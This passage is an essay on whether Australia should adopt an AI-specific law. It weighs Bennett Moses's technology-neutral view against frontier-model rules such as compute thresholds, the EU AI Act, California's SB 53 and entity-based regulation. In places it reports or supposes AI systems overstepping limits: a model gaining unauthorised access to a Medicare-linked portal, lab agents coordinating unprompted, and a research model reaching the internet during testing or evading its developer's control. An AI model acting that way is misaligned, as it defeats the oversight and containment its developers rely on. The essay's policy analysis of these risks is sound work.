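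Perhaps the best argument for an AI act concerns the companies that build the models. The charity Good Ancestors, in its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, argues that a technology-neutral approach may not protect consumers in practice because of how generative AI behaves and how companies supply it. Businesses that use a model often can't manage its risks, so Good Ancestors wants developers to bear the cost of the harm. In the hiring example, discrimination law deals mainly with the employer, who may have no way to inspect the training data. The 2023 group proposed that government buyers insist on documents describing a model's data, tests and known biases, but that would not help a private employer.

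The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* takes a middle position, recommending targeted, technology-neutral laws by default and technology-specific ones only where neutral laws are unlikely to work. This is close to Bennett Moses's rule, so the disagreement is largely about how often general law will fail.

Robodebt gives some support to both sides. The scheme was unlawful under existing law, but it ran for years anyway. The 2022 group noted that officials had not followed existing guidelines and concluded that stronger independent oversight might be necessary. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, add that political resistance to new rules on automated decisions leaves Australians relying at least partly on enforcement of existing law, including through public interest litigation.

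### What Australia decided

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. They included testing models, keeping people involved and letting people challenge automated decisions, as Abbott reported in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024). Bennett Moses does not appear to have made a submission on the proposal, but she took part in a 2025 discussion of AI and the law that Croucher, Bennett and colleagues published as *Panel Session 1* (2026).

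Australia's main digital regulators opposed new AI-specific laws. According to Cropp and Panichi (2024), in *Australian regulators, corporates warn against adoption of standalone AI law*, they feared that such laws would disturb the boundaries between their agencies. In November 2024, the Senate committee that received Bennett Moses's 2024 submission instead recommended a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI. It also wanted general-purpose models to count as high-risk, as iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

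The government moved away from that recommendation in 2025. In August the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, called for AI laws to be "a last resort". *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (Startup Daily, 2025) described a split within the governing party. The National AI Plan followed in December and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, builds on existing law and avoids a separate AI act.

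That is close to what Bennett Moses had been recommending since 2022, but there is no evidence that she influenced it. The committee she wrote to had recommended the opposite, and the regulators and the Productivity Commission had their own reasons.

The government changed course again in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI and national standards, with legislation due in early 2027. Information Age reported in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* that the standards would cover energy use by data centres and payment for Australian creative work. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) sets out the government's priorities for consumer safety. Several involve existing fields of law, including privacy, consumer protection and safety at work.

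In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, Neely (2026) describes the result as a series of duties with separate timetables. Under one of them, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. The duty applies even if a person reviews the output.

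Because the duty refers to a "computer program" and not to AI, it can cover hand-written scoring rules as well as trained models. Bennett Moses and her co-authors wanted that breadth, but in 2023 they called a proposal for this kind of notice inadequate. Under such a proposal, people learn that a program is involved, but no one has to test the program or give reasons for its decisions.

The newest plans do target AI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator and mandatory standards for every company offering frontier AI (the most capable models) in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of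 their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. The regulator could impose large penalties. Unlike the privacy duty, these standards would apply to a company because of the kind of AI it develops.

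## Whether the argument holds for the most capable AI

Most of the AI in Bennett Moses's submissions does a single job, such as ranking job applicants, and existing law applies to that job. A frontier model can do many jobs, and its developer can't predict what people will ask of it. Matthijs Maas, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), has gone furthest in adapting her idea to AI. He set out his approach in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) and expanded it in a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025).

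### Maas's version of the idea

Maas describes two common ways of regulating AI. A technology-centred approach deals with one application at a time, such as self-driving cars or chatbots. A law-centred approach focuses on how AI affects a field of law, such as copyright. Maas thinks both are useful, but that people who follow them tend to work in isolation. A committee on self-driving cars and one on medical AI might each spend a year on the same question, such as how far to trust a human supervisor who has little to do. He would add a third approach, which focuses on how AI changes what people do and when those changes need a legal response.

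Rayón-Viña (2026) explains in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* that the book divides AI into four layers. Computational techniques, at the bottom, produce capabilities. People use these capabilities in applications, which affect behaviour, relationships and power. With face recognition, for example, the technique may be a neural network, the capability is matching a face to a name, and the application is a police camera at a railway station. The effect may be that some people stop going to protests.

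A policymaker who follows Maas first asks whether an effect like this is a good reason for new regulation. If it is, the policymaker works out what kind of problem it is, using Maas's six "problem logics": ethical challenges, security threats, risks to physical safety, structural changes in society, benefits that people must cooperate to obtain, and disruption of the legal system itself. The kind of problem affects which remedy makes sense. Criminals who clone a customer's voice to empty a bank account create a security threat, and better identity checks might stop them. If voice cloning also means that courts can't trust recordings, the rules of evidence may have to change. The policymaker can then decide which problems to deal with first, when to act, and how to write a rule that others can adjust later.

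All this takes skilled staff and cooperation between departments. Rayón-Viña points out that many governments lack both, and that Maas does not explain in detail who would build or pay for them.

Maas agrees with Bennett Moses on a good deal. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, he names "technology" as the most misused word in technology law. But while she rejects the question of how to regulate a technology, he keeps the older approaches and adds to them. Chesterman (2026) reports in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that Maas doubts governments should ban AI techniques, because many have both harmful and harmless uses or don't match a particular harm. He would have regulators focus on capabilities instead. For advanced AI, his approach leaves more room than hers for a law about what a model can do, regardless of how anyone uses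 it.

### Danger before release

Bennett Moses's argument is easiest to defend when people use AI for something they already did without it. But some risks arise before a model is put to use. A model that is very good at writing software may also be good at breaking into computers, whether or not its developer wanted that. It could do damage while staff are still training or testing it, before there is any customer or job applicant for the law to protect.

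The Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation, raised a form of this objection in the same 2023 consultation to which Bennett Moses and her co-authors contributed. It agreed with them about ordinary applications, and recommended that regulators enforce existing law, explain how it applies to AI and update it where necessary. But it wrote that the government's discussion paper had ignored new risks to public safety from frontier models. It wanted these risks addressed through technical standards, international agreements and a government body that could make rules for model development. It has since described AI agents inside frontier laboratories that were each meant to work alone, but found one another and began working together without being explicitly told to.

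*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) helps to explain why different approaches might suit ordinary applications and frontier models. A company that builds a tool for a single task knows what people will do with it, so it can design the tool to comply with a rule about that activity. But the developer of a general-purpose model has no single activity to design for.

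One possible reply is that no risk comes from a model alone. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that a capability creates a risk only in combination with other things. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly argues that even a careful evaluation of a model is not enough to prevent harm, because harm also depends on the organisation that uses the model, and much of the relevant expertise lies outside AI companies.

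This applies inside a laboratory too. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2026) describes the approach as treating society and technology as one system. A model that can break into computers is far more dangerous if staff give it a network connection or are too rushed to watch it. This reply shows that the danger has several causes, but it does not identify an existing law that deals with them.

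Bennett Moses's definition of sociotechnical change covers both the things people make and what they do with them. Training a frontier model is an activity, and a law can govern it before anyone uses the model. Her argument against choosing the wrong target for regulation doesn't require lawmakers to wait until a product goes on sale.

Bennett Moses might accept the distinction that Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, makes between problems existing law can handle and those that need new rules. He thinks existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and unsafe products, as long as governments ensure that it applies. He finds that firm limits on AI that people could not control or contain are missing worldwide. He also wants rules that keep every AI system's actions traceable to a person, company or state.

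### Two test cases

Suppose criminals use a cheap open model to attack hospitals. The model lets them work faster and at lower cost, but they still get in through known security flaws that the hospitals have not fixed.

Cyberattacks that use AI fit Bennett Moses's view. A hospital that loses its patient records suffers the same harm whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. The law against breaking into computers covers the attacker in both cases, and requiring hospitals to fix known security flaws helps against both. A special offence of hacking with AI would add little. Controls on developers would miss attackers who download an open model and run it on their own machines.

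Making attacks easier still matters, since a law that worked when they required skill may not work when they don't. Legislators might reasonably raise minimum security standards, or require companies that sell access to models to check who is buying. If models began to find flaws faster than anyone could fix them, the case for controlling the models themselves would be much stronger. Chesterman notes that in mid-2026, worries about cybersecurity after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model were beginning to affect the debate about firm limits.

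A case inside a laboratory is harder for Bennett Moses's argument. Suppose that a research model gains limited internet access during testing, and staff cut the connection before it does any damage. The agents that the Gradient Institute described suggest that developers can't rule out such incidents. The company might respond by keeping later models offline, testing its containment and making sure it can stop a training job quickly.

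A lawyer applying Bennett Moses's checklist to the most capable AI would find few existing rules that fit. Computer crime law usually requires a person who meant to gain access without permission, negligence law requires damage, and consumer law requires a consumer. The checklist therefore points towards a new rule, which her theory allows, but the lawyer still has to decide what the rule should name.

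Her example of identical twins suggests asking whether people would object as much to the same result without the technology. If an employee connected an ordinary test computer to the internet without permission, it would be a minor security breach. Connecting a frontier model is more worrying because it may be able to act for itself once online. So the problem matches the technology, and her exception applies. A neutral rule that everyone must contain whatever might escape their control would be like her rule requiring only that cars be safe, in that it would be hard to disagree with but developers would not know how to follow it.

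A law aimed at "AI", however, would be far too broad, because it would cover systems that nobody needs to contain, such as spam filters. Legislators have to pick out the few models or companies that matter, and they have mostly done so by the amount of computation used in training.

### Laws that target models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021 mainly covered uses of AI. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The chapter's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of such models. The Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations such as additions or multiplications).

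A developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* concludes that this departure from neutrality widened the Act's scope and made it more likely to last. That is evidence against any general preference for neutral drafting, although it is too early to know how well the chapter will hold up over time.

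California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Every developer of such a model must publish certain information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's control, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

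Neither law fits the laboratory case closely. The EU Act generally exempts research and development until a company puts a model on the market or into service, although a developer that releases a high-risk model must also consider risks from its development. SB 53 covers internal use, but a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer is reportable only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Limited internet access alone would probably meet neither condition.

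### What a compute threshold misses

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. The table applies this to three imaginary models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above EU threshold? | Above California threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
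| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A single threshold can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used poor data, and the model is bad at anything dangerous. The EU's presumption still covers it, so the threshold is over-inclusive. Now suppose the 100-billion-parameter model was trained on a much better model's answers and is excellent at finding security flaws. It falls below both thresholds, so they are under-inclusive.

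Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. The threshold also needs frequent updates. If better methods halve the computation required for a given ability every year, then three years after a model is trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, developers will be able to match it with only 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the EU's threshold. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone asks a question, and a threshold for training computation does not count this.

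LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes this as a difficulty with proxies, the terms that stand in for a law's real purpose. Someone who bans vehicles from a park, for instance, may not have thought about electric wheelchairs or drones. American rules on supercomputers are a closer precedent for compute thresholds. Maas notes that the government revised its threshold six times, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001, a more than 400-fold increase.

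Companies may also design around a proxy. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives the example of European law on genetically modified organisms, which encouraged what the legal scholar Dan Burk calls "perverse innovations", products that comply with a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. A developer might likewise choose a training method because it stays under the limit.

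Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is a rough guide to capability, but that outsiders can check it and developers can estimate it before training starts, when the model's capabilities can't yet be measured. Training on this scale is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most small firms. They recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models regulators should examine more closely.

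The EU Act works partly in this way. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act, which is close to Bennett Moses's advice to leave technical details to bodies that can revise them. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them, which is a weaker safeguard against the problem with supercomputers.

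Schuett prefers to combine several elements in a definition, such as a technical method and a use, so that the weaknesses of any one matter less. He also disputes that the method is irrelevant to the harm. In his view, a recruiting system that uses simple statistics poses different risks from one that uses supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This is a fair warning about Bennett Moses's approach, because two systems can treat the same applicant equally badly and still differ in how easily anyone can find the fault.

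### Targeting the company

Another way to avoid relying on a single number is to regulate the developer. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A feature of the company, such as very high spending on AI research and development, would trigger regulation. A regulator would look at the whole business, including its security and how it manages risk, much as financial regulators supervise a bank and not only its individual loans.

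This approach suits the laboratory case better than a rule about released models, because the danger in the laboratory comes from how a company runs its research, and the remedies are mostly changes to its procedures. Chesterman's account of power in the industry also supports it, since he observes that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards. SB 53 already takes this approach in part through its revenue test, as do the standards for frontier AI companies that the Australian government announced in November 2026.

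Bennett Moses could accept such a law more easily than one about AI in general, because it targets organisations carrying out a dangerous activity. But the law would still have to specify which research counts, so it would not entirely avoid defining the technology. Spending is also an imperfect proxy for danger, because a rich company might spend its money on harmless products and a small one might adapt an open model for something dangerous. The law would need a second trigger to cover the small company, perhaps one based on what a model can do.

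### Repairing old law or leaving it alone

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, starts from the same premise as Bennett Moses, that old, general law covers most of what people do with new technology. He concludes that legislatures should do very little. He argues that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general", and that judges should make most of it gradually, as they decide cases about contracts, injuries and property.

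Some of Dickinson's evidence is a problem for Bennett Moses as well as for supporters of AI acts. She relies on agencies to keep technical rules up to date, but he argues that American rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid it. He also describes how Mississippi's age-verification law for social media led Bluesky, a small competitor to the main platforms, to leave the state. A revenue test like California's is one way to protect small firms from the heaviest costs.

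Dickinson's case study of a bad statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Chesterman notes that the Act, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Bennett Moses would call the law over-inclusive and want the legislature to fix it.

The premise they share does not settle how much lawmakers should do. If most old law works, legislators can spend their time on the parts that don't, some of which judges cannot fix. It took a statute, for example, to make thefts like those at the Irvine fertility clinic a crime. Judges also have to wait for someone to sue. The welfare recipients whom Robodebt wrongly billed had the law on their side for years before the scheme ended.

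The common law has a rule about dangerous things that escape. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless himself. A court might one day extend that reasoning to a model that escaped from a laboratory, although Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into ordinary negligence in 1994. But the neighbour could sue because his mine had flooded. When a research model gains internet access and harms no one, nobody has grounds to sue, and outsiders may never hear of it unless a statute requires the developer to report it.
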